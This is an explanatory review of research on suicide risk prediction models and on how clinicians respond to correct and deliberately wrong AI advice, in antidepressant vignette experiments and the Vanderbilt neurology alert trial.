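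Over 180 days there were 514 suicide attempts. Screening alone placed 237 of them in its highest-risk group, and the model alone placed another 73 in its own. The patients only the model picked out were mostly men with long medical records. About a quarter of them had no earlier visit coded for suicidal thoughts or an attempt, compared with 7% of those only screening picked out.

Clinicians' and models' errors differ, but perhaps less than one would hope. Three-quarters of the patients whom only the model caught already had suicidal thoughts or behaviour in their records, which a clinician could have read. *Machine Learning Prediction of Suicide Risk Does Not Identify Patients Without Traditional Risk Factors* (Cruz, Shortreed and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar finding. Both the clinician and the model are likely to miss a patient who has no history and denies suicidal thoughts.

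The more accurate method also varies by setting. Within Vanderbilt, screening beat the model in the general emergency department, but the model did far better in the psychiatric one. In *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification*, a study of American Indian emergency patients, a short questionnaire caught 18% of the visits that preceded a suicide attempt or death within 90 days, while a model set to flag roughly the top 5% of visits by predicted risk caught 43%. None of the patients who died by suicide had screened positive in the 90 days before their death.

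Accuracy also depends on the model. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* (Haroz, Rebman and colleagues, 2024) tested two published models. One had an AUC of 0.81 and the other 0.68, barely better than the 0.66 for screening. A clinician therefore can't tell from a general claim that models beat screening whether the model in her own clinic does.

### The dispute over prediction

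Some researchers conclude from results like these that statistical predictions should count for more. A model applies the same weights to every patient, can read far more of the record than a clinician has time to, and doesn't get tired. *Risk stratification using data from electronic medical records better predicts suicide risks* reports an early case in which records predicted risk better than clinicians' checklist ratings, at Barwon Health, an Australian service. The checklist was easy to beat, however, because its main purpose was to document for legal reasons that somebody had considered suicide risk. More recently, Xiao, Walsh and colleagues (2026) argued in *Suicide Risk Models Are Ready—Our Health Systems Are Not* that models are advancing faster than health systems' shared ways of evaluating, choosing and maintaining them.

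England's official position is close to the opposite. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for the health service, published *Self-harm* in September 2022, and its website listed no later revision in May 2026. A letter to clinicians, *Managing risk and safety planning within mental health services*, quotes the four relevant recommendations. The first begins "Do not use risk assessment tools and scales to predict future suicide". The second forbids using such tools to decide who gets treatment or who is discharged. The other two apply the same bans to "global risk stratification into low, medium or high risk". The University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment* explains that clinicians should instead focus on what the person needs and how to keep them safe.

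NICE's objection to rationing care by risk category applies equally to clinicians and software. The ratings that clinicians gave at Mass General Brigham and in the veterans' service are the sort of categories it rejects. If the veterans' service had offered help only to patients with an intermediate or high acute rating, it would have turned away half of those who died within 30 days. Spittal and colleagues found the same problem in their review of machine learning models, which classified as low risk more than half of the people who later died by suicide or came to hospital after self-harm. They judged the models no better than the old questionnaires and saw no grounds for changing the guidelines.

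NHS England calls fixed risk categories "unacceptable". According to NB Medical, its reasoning is that suicidal impulses fluctuate so much that some people have no plan minutes before they act. That must limit any forecast, but forecasting is still possible, since the outpatient model at Mass General Brigham reached 0.87.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, criticize NICE for drawing definitive recommendations from an evidence review that included very few studies. Their criticism of the process is reasonable, but weak evidence against the tools does not show that they work. Spittal and colleagues later reached much the same conclusion as NICE, and rated most of the machine learning studies as at high or unclear risk of bias.

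Much of the disagreement is about how predictions are used. The evidence is strong against using a score to refuse someone care, whoever produces the score, but weaker against using one to prompt a question that nobody would otherwise have asked. Also, the NICE guideline is about people who have harmed themselves, all of whom should get a full assessment anyway. A neurology patient with a tremor doesn't get that assessment by default, so a flag can add more.

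### Why a clinician may not match the formula

The gain at Vanderbilt came from combining the scores with a formula. The researchers knew the outcome of every visit, so they could compare ways of combining the scores before choosing one. A clinician has to combine her own impression with a risk score for one patient at a time, usually without learning the outcome. Wilimitis and colleagues list having clinicians combine the two themselves as a subject for future work.

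The nurses also asked their questions without seeing the model's score, so the score could not influence the answers as it would in a clinic. A nurse who sees a high score might press a reluctant patient harder, which would be useful, and one who sees a low score might hurry. Either way, the answers would differ from those that went into the formula.

Double counting is another risk. Suppose a psychiatrist thinks a patient is in danger because he took an overdose last year, and the model's score is high for the same reason. If she treats the score as new evidence, she will count the overdose twice. A formula fitted to both clinicians' judgments and model scores can allow for this overlap, but the psychiatrist would have to know what had driven the score to do so herself.

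Even when two judgements are independent, their joint accuracy depends heavily on the rule for combining them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 hypothetical patients will attempt suicide. The model catches 60 of them and the clinician 50, each wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,900, and their errors are unrelated.

| Who gets help | True cases reached | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone the model flags | 60 | 990 | 6% |
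| Anyone the clinician is worried about | 50 | 990 | 5% |
| Anyone picked out by either | 80 | 1,881 | 4% |
| Only those picked out by both | 30 | 99 | 23% |

Adding a clinician to the model can therefore raise the number of true cases reached from 60 to 80 or halve it to 30, even though neither becomes more or less skilled. If the model has already flagged every true case that worries the clinician, the "either" rule still reaches only the model's 60.

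An alert that a clinician may dismiss can easily turn into the "both" rule. The flag appears, the clinician asks about suicide, the patient says no, and the clinician closes the alert. That is reasonable if the patient is telling the truth, but Wilimitis and colleagues note that many people at high risk deny suicidal thoughts. They see promise in using the model first to decide whom to screen, but caution that screening would need testing among the patients the model selects. A screen that performs well across a whole hospital may do worse in that group.

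People in the experiments that Berger and colleagues reanalysed were poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice, so there is little reason to expect clinicians to find a good rule by instinct. A randomised trial of clinicians using a risk score is under way. According to Syfrah, a website that tracks clinical trials, it began in February 2025 and aims to enrol 4,000 people who come to an emergency department with a psychiatric problem. The researchers randomly assign whether each patient's clinician receives the score, then count suicide attempts over the next six months. They expect fewer attempts when clinicians see the score, and will also check whether any drop comes from changes in clinicians' decisions.

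## Doctors given wrong or contrary advice in two experiments

Until that trial's results are available, the closest evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which clinicians make decisions about written descriptions of invented patients. Because no real patient is at risk, researchers can deliberately give bad advice. Two of these experiments are about psychiatric treatment. In the first, an expert panel decided beforehand which treatments were correct, so the researchers could count mistakes. The second had no agreed correct treatments, but the researchers recorded each doctor's opinion before showing them the AI's advice.

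### Choosing an antidepressant

Prescribing for depression involves a lot of trial and error, and about a third of patients are still not in remission after trying as many as four drugs. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested whether advice from a machine learning model would improve the choice of drug. They recruited prescribers over two days in August 2019, partly through an advertisement on a Facebook page for continuing medical education. Of the 220 whose answers they analysed, 195 (89%) were psychiatrists, and the typical participant had prescribed antidepressants for ten years. The experiment took place three years before the release of ChatGPT, so clinicians' habits with AI advice may well have changed since.

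Each prescriber worked through 17 cases, built from five invented patients whose names and ages changed between appearances. Every patient had depression and had already tried one drug without success. Each also had one condition that made some antidepressants a bad idea, and another that looked relevant but wasn't.

Five cases came with no advice, so each prescriber treated each patient once unaided. The other twelve came with a list of five drugs and a score for how likely the patient was to stay on each. The researchers had made up the lists without using a model, and the top drug was correct in eight cases and wrong in four. For a patient with heart disease from high blood pressure, for instance, the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine, which guidelines rank lower for such patients. The top drug's score fell in the same range whether the drug was correct or wrong, so a prescriber could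 catch the mistake only by thinking about the patient.

Five senior psychopharmacologists had rated each of 24 antidepressants for each patient as a best choice (1 point), a fair choice (0.5) or a worst choice (0). Prescribers earned the points for the drug they picked, so their average scores are not percentages of correct answers.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prescribers without advice | 0.357 |
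| Prescribers with correct advice | 0.384 |
| Prescribers with wrong advice | 0.299 |
| Prescribers, all cases with advice | 0.356 |
| Always taking the top recommendation | 0.667 |

Wrong advice lowered prescribers' scores, while correct advice raised them by so little that the gain could be chance. Because correct advice was twice as common as wrong advice, the two effects cancelled out almost exactly, and prescribers did no better with the advice than without it.

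The results show far more under-reliance than over-reliance, although Jacobs and colleagues present them mainly as a warning about over-reliance. Over-reliance certainly occurred, and if the prescribers who took the wrong recommendation were otherwise average, the drop in the score means that wrong advice changed about one choice in six. But taking a correct recommendation always earned a full point, so an average of 0.384 means that prescribers took it at most 38% of the time. The rest of the time, they chose a drug that the experts thought worse than the recommended one.

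A prescriber who followed every correct recommendation and matched the average unaided score of 0.357 when the recommendation was wrong would have scored (1 + 1 + 0.357) ÷ 3 = 0.786. The actual prescribers scored 0.356, which is 0.430 lower. Failure to use correct recommendations accounts for 0.411 of that gap, and wrong recommendations account for the other 0.019.

Always following the screen scored 0.667 because the researchers made eight of the twelve recommendations correct, so the score doesn't show that psychiatrists should always follow it. If only four had been correct, the same strategy would have scored 0.333, slightly worse than no advice. The scoring also gives equal credit for moving from a worst choice to a fair one and from a fair choice to the best, but for a patient with heart disease the first improvement probably matters much more.

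There is some doubt about the answer key too. Working alone, the prescribers averaged less than 0.5, the score for picking a fair drug every time. Experienced psychiatrists may really prescribe that badly, or some of the gap may be due to local habits, since the experts all came from the northeastern United States.

Prescribers also had no way to find out how good the advice was. The researchers labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model so that prescribers wouldn't form a general opinion of the advice's accuracy. It can be reasonable to ignore advice from an unfamiliar source, so the design may have caused some of the under-reliance.

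Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Reading mammograms is very different from making decisions about antidepressants, but the first ten suggestions gave the radiologists a decent reason to trust the later ones.

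A clinician who receives suicide risk flags is in a different position from the doctors in both experiments. She sees flags from the same model every week but seldom learns whether they were right.

Prescribers who described themselves as "not at all familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% among the "extremely familiar". Greater familiarity also went with lower scores, higher confidence and higher ratings of how helpful the advice had been. These associations fit poorly with the obvious explanation, that people who know how models fail are warier of them.

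The 5% is also odd because picking at random from the 24 drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time. A competent prescriber who never looked at the recommendation should match it more often than that, because it was one of the best choices two-thirds of the time. Either the self-described experts were deliberately avoiding the recommended drug, or some of them were rushing through the survey to get the $20 gift card. The published averages don't show which explanation is right, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on this result.

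Prescribers rated themselves almost as confident with wrong advice (3.62 out of 5) as with correct advice (3.65) or no advice (3.67). They rated the wrong recommendations slightly less helpful than the correct ones (3.40 against 3.52), which suggests they faintly sensed a problem, but not enough to keep their performance from falling.

### Whether explanations protect against wrong advice

A common proposal for preventing over-reliance is to have the software explain its advice, so clinicians can see when the reasoning is bad. Jacobs and colleagues compared three kinds of explanation with no explanation. The first, a placebo, was only a statement that recommendations came from patients' diagnosis codes. The second, a feature-based explanation, listed four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. The third gave prescribing rules of thumb, such as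 favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

| Explanation | Score with correct advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

None of the explanations made correct advice noticeably more useful. Prescribers had the lowest score in the experiment, 0.262, when wrong advice came with a feature-based explanation. This was clearly below the 0.357 they scored with no advice, but not significantly below the 0.298 they scored when wrong advice came with no explanation. The results therefore don't establish that the explanation made wrong advice more persuasive. It is safer to conclude that listing features failed to protect prescribers from wrong advice.

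Jacobs and colleagues suggest that feature lists mislead because they contain limited information that is easy to take in. But the placebo contained even less information, and prescribers who saw it with wrong advice scored 0.311.

A more likely reason is that the four facts are true of the patient whether or not the drug suits her, so reading them doesn't help the prescriber notice a mistake. A rule of thumb gives the prescriber a principle to check the drug against. When the advice was wrong, scores were highest with the rules of thumb, which is consistent with this explanation, although the difference could be due to chance.

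A risk flag that came with a list of features would have the same weakness. The 84-year-old's recorded overdose, for example, was really a mix-up over heart tablets. A clinician who already knew about the tablets would see "overdose" on the list and realise that the model had misread the record, but anyone else would take it as a very good reason to believe the flag.

Later experiments mostly find that explanations do little to protect clinicians from wrong AI advice. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received a biased answer from a language model often failed to improve on their first diagnosis, or got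 worse. Letting them read the model's step-by-step reasoning did not reduce the effect.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarizes the clinical research as showing that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. In signal detection terms, explanations seem to shift bias more than discrimination.

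There are exceptions. In the hotel-review experiment, highlighted words helped people a little, and *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes the wider evidence as mixed. The effect may depend on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested several formats across three studies. On one task, people who saw explanations from a language model usually agreed with correct predictions but were the least likely to recover from wrong ones, though the differences between formats were not statistically significant. On another task, people who saw explanations did best at both.

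The effect may also depend on the reader. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* describes work by Xu and colleagues on skin diagnoses, in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced primary care physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Those physicians weren't skin specialists, which is mildly reassuring about a neurologist deciding how to respond to a suicide risk flag, although primary care physicians probably see rashes far more often than neurologists ask about suicide.

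### Primary care physicians who disagreed with the AI

Jacobs and colleagues report averages, which aren't enough to calculate the two reliance ratios or tell which prescribers changed their minds. In *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025) followed individual doctors through a single decision. They invited 10,000 American physicians in family or internal medicine to take an online survey in 2023 and analysed 420 complete responses.

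Every physician read about a 33-year-old woman. For half of them she had symptoms of depression, and the question was whether to prescribe an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant. For the other half she had symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and the question was whether to refer her for a formal assessment. The experiment then went through three steps:

1. The physician rated, on a five-point scale, whether the patient was a good candidate for the prescription or referral.
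2. The physician read a short or long description of an invented AI tool called MedAssist.
3. The physician saw MedAssist's result, which at random either recommended treatment or recommended against it, and answered yes or no to whether she would prescribe or refer.

"Treatment" here covers both the prescription and the referral. The numbers of physicians in the table come from the percentages and confidence intervals the paper reports, and they add up to the full 420.

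| First judgement | MedAssist's advice | Physicians | Changed their decision | Said they would have decided differently without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against treatment | Treat | 30 | 20 (66.7%) | 8 (26.7%) |
| Against treatment | Don't treat | 33 | 6 (18.2%) | 2 (6.1%) |
| For treatment | Don't treat | 181 | 39 (21.5%) | 48 (26.5%) |
| For treatment | Treat | 176 | 8 (4.5%) | 12 (6.8%) |

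Two-thirds of the physicians who opposed treatment switched when MedAssist recommended it. This is a big effect, but it is based on 30 people.

The 66.7% figure also overstates the AI's effect. Among physicians who opposed treatment and whose AI agreed with them, 18.2% still switched to favouring it. The most likely reason is that the first question used a five-point scale and the final one allowed only yes or no. Physicians near the middle of the scale had to choose a side, and some who thought the patient a poor candidate might still have been willing to refer her. If a similar share of the 30 physicians advised to treat would have switched regardless, the advice accounts for about 48 of the 66.7 percentage points.

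The same subtraction for physicians who initially favoured treatment gives 17 percentage points (21.5% minus 4.5%). Both figures compare one kind of advice with the other, because no group made the decision without MedAssist.

Ryan and colleagues conclude that physicians are much more willing to follow an AI's advice to act than its advice to hold back. That would matter for risk flags, which always prompt action. However, MedAssist expressed more certainty when it recommended treatment than when it recommended against it, so the physicians may have followed the more confident advice whatever its content.

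Physicians who initially decided against treatment may also have been easier to persuade. Of the 420 physicians, 357 (85%) first judged the patient a good candidate, and those who took the less common view may not have been very sure of it. Because so many more physicians started out in favour of treatment, the AI's advice against it changed more decisions (39) than its advice to treat (20).

Ryan and colleagues did not ask experts whether the patient should have the prescription or the referral, so their experiment measures how much the advice influenced physicians but not which changes were improvements. If the 85% were right, the 20 physicians who switched to treatment corrected a mistake and the 39 who switched away from it made one. A switch rate of 66.7% would then be quite good. If the 85% were wrong, the 20 made a mistake and the 39 corrected one, and the same rate would be alarming.

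Neither the amount of information about MedAssist nor the type of decision made a difference to what physicians decided. In a companion paper from the same survey, *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) found that physicians in the prescribing scenario reported less trust in the AI and more reliance on their own examination than those in the referral scenario, even though the two groups' decisions followed much the same pattern. The differences in attitude were small, about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale, and came from exploratory analyses.

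### Whether fear of lawsuits explains the switching

Ryan and colleagues suggest legal liability as a possible explanation. If the patient later comes to harm, a physician who turned down a recommended treatment may feel more exposed than one who treated against the AI's advice. They use the same idea to explain why, of the 30 physicians who opposed treatment and were told to treat, 20 switched but only 8 said they would have decided differently without the AI. The others may have been hiding the AI's influence for fear of liability.

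Of the 30 doctors, 20 switched their decision after the advice, and 8 said it had persuaded them. About five or six would probably have switched without it, which leaves about 14 or 15 whom it persuaded, still more than the 8 who said so. At least 12 of the 20 claimed that they would have reached their new decision on their own, though it contradicted the one they had given minutes earlier.

Physicians who gave up on treatment, by contrast, over-reported the AI's influence. Only 39 of them changed their decision, but 48 said they would have decided differently without the AI. Fear of liability doesn't explain this well, because a physician who withheld treatment on an AI's advice would seem to have at least as much to hide. She might instead want a machine to blame, but an explanation that could fit both under-reporting and over-reporting doesn't explain very much. It seems simpler to suppose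 that people are bad at knowing what they would have done.

Legal research gives the idea partial support. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked people to judge an invented malpractice case in which a patient with ovarian cancer was harmed after a doctor either accepted or rejected an AI's advice on chemotherapy dose. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

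When the AI had recommended the standard dose, 1,202 American adults rated doctors who accepted the advice 5.45 on average and those who rejected it 4.74. Among 248 German physicians, who stand in for the medical experts that German courts appoint, the averages were 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI had recommended a non-standard dose, doctors who accepted the advice and those who rejected it received about the same ratings.

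A doctor therefore has some reason to worry about rejecting an AI's advice, at least when the advice matches standard care. But this doesn't explain the asymmetry in the survey. An SSRI is a standard treatment for depression, and withholding one from an unsuitable patient is also standard, so the 148 physicians who treated the patient after MedAssist advised against it should have been nervous too. Liability could explain why they weren't only if it weighed more heavily on doctors who fail to act than on those who act. Tacconelli and colleagues didn't test that, because the doctor in their study chose between two doses of a drug.

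Their study also measured how other people judge doctors, which may not be what doctors think about when they decide. A direct test would be to tell a random half of the physicians that the AI's recommendation will go into the patient's record. Ryan and colleagues cite a study of radiologists in which this kind of knowledge affected how much they deferred to the AI, even when it was wrong. Their own survey didn't vary this, so we can only guess whether liability influenced the psychiatric decisions.

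### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, of how wrong advice from a language model affects doctors' diagnoses. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model). The researchers gave one group the original recommendations and the other group a version with deliberate errors in three of the six.

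Three other physicians, who didn't know which group was which, marked the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points overall and 18.3 points for the top diagnosis alone.

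These averages include the three patients for whom both groups had sound advice. If the errors did not lower scores on those three, the gap on the other three must have been about twice as large, or 28 points overall and 37 for the top diagnosis. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT's advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial's title attributes the 14-point gap to automation bias, but the trial didn't isolate that effect because it had no group without ChatGPT. The gap measures the difference between good advice and partly bad advice. A physician who spotted all three planted errors and worked out those diagnoses herself would show no automation bias, but she would probably still score lower than a colleague who had three more correct answers to look at. Jacobs and colleagues avoided this problem by having every prescriber treat the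 same patients unaided.

The trial didn't test whether the training worked, because every physician in it had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have done worse, or about the same. The results do show that 20 hours of teaching about AI doesn't guarantee that physicians will catch its errors.

### Experience and the pull of wrong advice

Ryan and colleagues relate their findings to earlier work by Gaube and colleagues, in which doctors with less expertise in a task were more likely to accept an AI's advice. That would help explain why primary care physicians changed their answers so much in one experiment and psychiatrists so little in the other. But the experiments also differed in other ways, including the number of possible answers. A physician who changes her mind about a yes-or-no question ends up agreeing with the AI, while a psychiatrist who reconsiders a drug still has 23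 others to choose from.

A pilot study of mostly nurses had similar results. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants reported trusting incorrect recommendations less than correct ones, but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The paper contrasts this with an experiment by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists, working in their own specialty, relied little on AI advice, whether it was correct or incorrect.

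Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, compared trainees with fully trained clinicians. Their software reads a child's records, underlines behaviours that match the diagnostic criteria for autism and suggests whether the child meets them. Twenty-one clinicians each judged four real cases, two with the software and two without, and the researchers deliberately included cases that the software got wrong. The clinicians' accuracy was 57% with the software and 67% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

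The paper also reports that when the software was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and trained clinicians 67% of the time. The published percentages imply that these figures come from four decisions by trainees and six by trained clinicians. Trainees may well be more easily misled, as the inexperienced radiologists were, but ten decisions are weak evidence of this. The clinicians' confidence was high whether the software was right or wrong, as it was among the antidepressant prescribers.

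### Experiments with suicide risk advice

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that records how mental health clinicians respond to a mixture of correct and incorrect suicide risk flags, although searches turn up several similar studies. Van Zyl's main experimental evidence for warning psychologists about automation bias is a randomised trial of physicians.

*Effectiveness of generative AI-large language models' recognition of veteran suicide risk* compares language models with mental health providers on written cases of veterans at different levels of risk. There is no sign that the providers saw the models' answers before giving their own, so the comparison is evidence about whose judgement is better, but not about what clinicians do when a model disagrees with them.

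In *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS*, clinicians applied a suicide risk tool to two invented patients, one with a higher risk profile than the other, during interviews about whether the tool was useful and acceptable. The interviews record clinicians' opinions of the tool, and the antidepressant experiment shows how much such opinions can differ from behaviour.

An experiment on suicide risk would need a right answer for each invented patient, such as a risk level that experts agree on. The veterans' cases nearly provide one. Litschi and colleagues had a panel of experts draft six cases, then asked clinicians and suicide researchers to rate each patient's short-term and long-term risk. The raters agreed on four cases, and the team revised the other two. About 42 social workers, counsellors and psychologists later rated four cases each. To test reliance, researchers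 would have to show participants a flag after their first rating, make it wrong for some of the patients, and ask them to rate the risk again.

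## Pop-up suicide risk alerts in Vanderbilt neurology clinics

Vignette experiments leave out the pressures of a busy clinic. Walsh and colleagues ran a trial at three neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center to test how clinicians respond to suicide risk flags during ordinary appointments. The trial ran from August 2022 to February 2023, and its results came out in January 2025. The researchers knew of no earlier randomised trial of such a system. They randomly varied whether the flag appeared as a pop-up that interrupted the clinician or as an icon in the patient's chart.

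### The model and its 2% threshold

The flags came from the Vanderbilt Suicide Attempt and Ideation Likelihood model (VSAIL), which Wilimitis and colleagues had combined with nurses' screening. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues describe VSAIL in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (2021) as a random forest, which pools the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on the records of 3,250 patients who had attempted suicide and 12,695 who had not. It uses the past five years of the patient's record and neighbourhood deprivation, but these don't show what the patient is thinking today.

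The 2% threshold comes from a test run with the scores hidden between June 2019 and April 2020. In the parts of the hospital that did not already screen everyone, the top tenth of visits had scores of 2% or more. These 6,517 visits included 29 of the 58 that were followed by a recorded suicide attempt within 30 days. The threshold therefore had a sensitivity of 50% and a positive predictive value of about 0.45%, meaning that about one in 225 flags would be correct.

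The model's raw predictions were too high because about one in five patients in its training data had attempted suicide, far more than at ordinary visits. A score of 2% therefore didn't mean a 2% risk. The researchers corrected the predictions using outcomes from the first five months of the test. This improved calibration overall, but high scores still seem to have overstated the risk.

Even a PPV this low may justify asking patients about suicide. If asking takes a minute, as the researchers assume, clinicians would spend less than four hours questioning patients for each one who would go on to attempt suicide. But that estimate comes from hospital stays, emergency visits and day surgery, and the PPV could easily be lower among neurology outpatients.

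### Pop-up against icon

The pop-up appeared when a clinician opened the patient's chart after check-in. A copy of the trial's registry entry, BiotechHunter's *Clinical Decision Support to Prevent Suicide*, lists the five possible responses:

- Screen the patient with the Columbia scale. The alert closes once the clinician has completed the form.
- Agree to screen in some other way. The alert closes immediately.
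- Disagree with the alert and give a reason.
- Report that the patient has already had a face-to-face screen.
- Dismiss the pop-up, which leaves the icon in the chart.

In the other group, clinicians saw only the icon, labelled "elevated suicide risk score", in a panel at the side of the screen. Hovering over it opened the same window, and clicking on the window gave the same five choices. The software randomised each flagged visit separately, so the same neurologist could get a pop-up for one patient and an icon for the next. Of the 71 clinicians who took part, most were senior or trainee doctors and five were psychologists.

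| | Pop-up | Icon |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to screen | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Documented assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |
| Documented share of decisions to screen | 52% | 92% |

The pop-up was far more effective at getting clinicians to say they would screen. The estimated odds of choosing to screen were between 6 and 49 times as high, which is imprecise but a large effect even at the low end.

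Both groups received flags from the same model with the same wording, so trust in the prediction can't explain the difference. Most clinicians who passed over the icon probably didn't notice it or chose not to open it. With a passive flag, the log looks the same whether the clinician disagreed or never looked, so it would be a mistake to count all those visits as under-reliance, where a clinician weighs good advice and rejects it.

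### What happened after the click

Vanderbilt University Medical Center announced that the pop-ups led doctors to conduct assessments for 42% of alerts. This is an overstatement, because 42% is the share of visits at which the clinician clicked to say that an assessment would happen. There were 121 such clicks, and two reviewers who read the records found a documented assessment after only 63 of them.

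Some clinicians may have agreed to screen "in some other way" just to get rid of the window. That option required no form or reason and cleared the alert for good, whereas dismissing the pop-up left the icon behind. The Columbia option stayed open until the clinician finished the form, so most of the 58 undocumented decisions probably came from clinicians who chose to screen in some other way. The trial's main outcome counted both options as a decision to screen.

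Clinicians who override drug alerts do not always do the monitoring they say they will. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied primary care prescribers who overrode warnings about drug interactions. Among the overrides the researchers considered appropriate, 121 gave the reason "will monitor as recommended", but the records showed that monitoring in only 43 cases (35.5%). The sample came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so the typical prescriber may be more reliable. Still, "will monitor" is one of the most common reasons for overriding drug alerts, according to *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*.

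*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* provides cruder evidence from two Saudi hospitals. Staff rarely typed a reason for overriding an alert, and 68% of the entries they did type were nonsense such as "CCCC".

The gap at Vanderbilt also has more innocent explanations. A neurologist might ask about suicide, hear "no", and not write it down. The alert also had a comment box, and 32 of the 40 comments clinicians left were about whether they had screened the patient or whether the result was negative. Some clinicians may have thought a comment was enough of a record.

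Timing could also have contributed, because the pop-up appeared before the clinician spoke with the patient. A clinician could sincerely agree to ask about suicide and then spend the whole appointment discussing a tremor. Junior doctors told Newton and colleagues that they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a chart to do something else.

Clinicians had to notice the icon, hover over it and click before they could respond, so the 12 who chose to screen were probably keen to do so. That could explain the icon group's 92% follow-through rate, even if icons don't make clinicians more conscientious. If the pop-up group contained the same proportion of keen clinicians, they would account for about 11 of its 121 decisions to screen and 10 of its 63 documented assessments. The pop-up would then have produced the other 110 decisions and 53 documented assessments, a follow-through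 rate of about 48%.

A trial of pop-ups for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure shows the risk of judging an alert only by what doctors do inside its window. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, report that doctors overrode 59.6% of the alerts and deferred another 14.6%. When they accepted a recommended order, they signed it from within the alert only about a third of the time. Yet 49.9% of patients whose doctors saw the alerts got treatment in line with the recommendations, compared with 34.6% of patients whose doctors did not. Some doctors apparently closed the window and then acted on its advice.

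Clinicians in the Vanderbilt pop-up group therefore assessed at least 63 patients, if their notes are accurate, and perhaps many more. The documented rates of 22% and 4% are a better guide than the clicks, though a phrase as brief as "denied SI" (the patient denied suicidal ideation) could count as documentation.

### The comparison with the year before

Walsh and colleagues also compared the pop-up group with patients at similar predicted risk who visited the same clinics a year earlier, before the alerts began. The earlier patients had documented assessments at 64 of 832 visits (7.7%), so the pop-up appears to have nearly tripled the rate. This comparison is much weaker than the randomised one.

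During the trial, two people reviewed the record of every visit. For the earlier year, the researchers searched the notes for phrases the reviewers had picked out, which would miss assessments worded differently. The trial also gave clinicians a new form for recording their answers, so some of the increase could come from better record-keeping.

The icon group's rate of 4% is also suspiciously low. It was about half the previous year's rate, although an icon should hardly discourage anyone from asking about suicide. Clinicians who had got used to pop-ups may have taken the absence of one to mean that the patient was not at risk, which would be an error of omission.

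A more likely explanation may be that the trial did not count every documented assessment. All the assessments it reports followed a click to screen. But at the previous year's rate of 7.7%, clinicians would have documented about 23 assessments at the 295 icon visits where nobody clicked. If the trial left out assessments made without a click, the figures for both groups are too low and not comparable with the previous year's rate.

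### Why the trial can't measure calibrated reliance

No patient in either group had a recorded suicide attempt or episode of suicidal thoughts in the 30 days after a flagged visit. The average predicted risk was about 3.4%, so if the scores had been accurate, about 20 of the 596 visits would have preceded an attempt. At the silent test's rate of one in 225, the expected number would be between two and three, with about a 7% chance of seeing none.

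The lack of recorded suicidal thoughts is more surprising. In the silent test, suicidal thoughts were recorded after about one in 23 of the highest-scoring visits. That rate would suggest up to 26 cases in the trial. Neurology outpatients may be at much lower risk than hospital patients with the same score. Vanderbilt's records would also not include anyone who told no one about their suicidal thoughts or went to another hospital.

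The trial recorded no suicide attempts, so it cannot show whether clinicians chose the right patients to screen. Screening a random 42% of the flagged patients would have produced the same main result as screening the 42% who most needed it. The trial also did not record how neurologists judged each patient's risk before they saw the flag. Calculating the reliance ratios requires both that initial judgment and whether the decision to screen was right.

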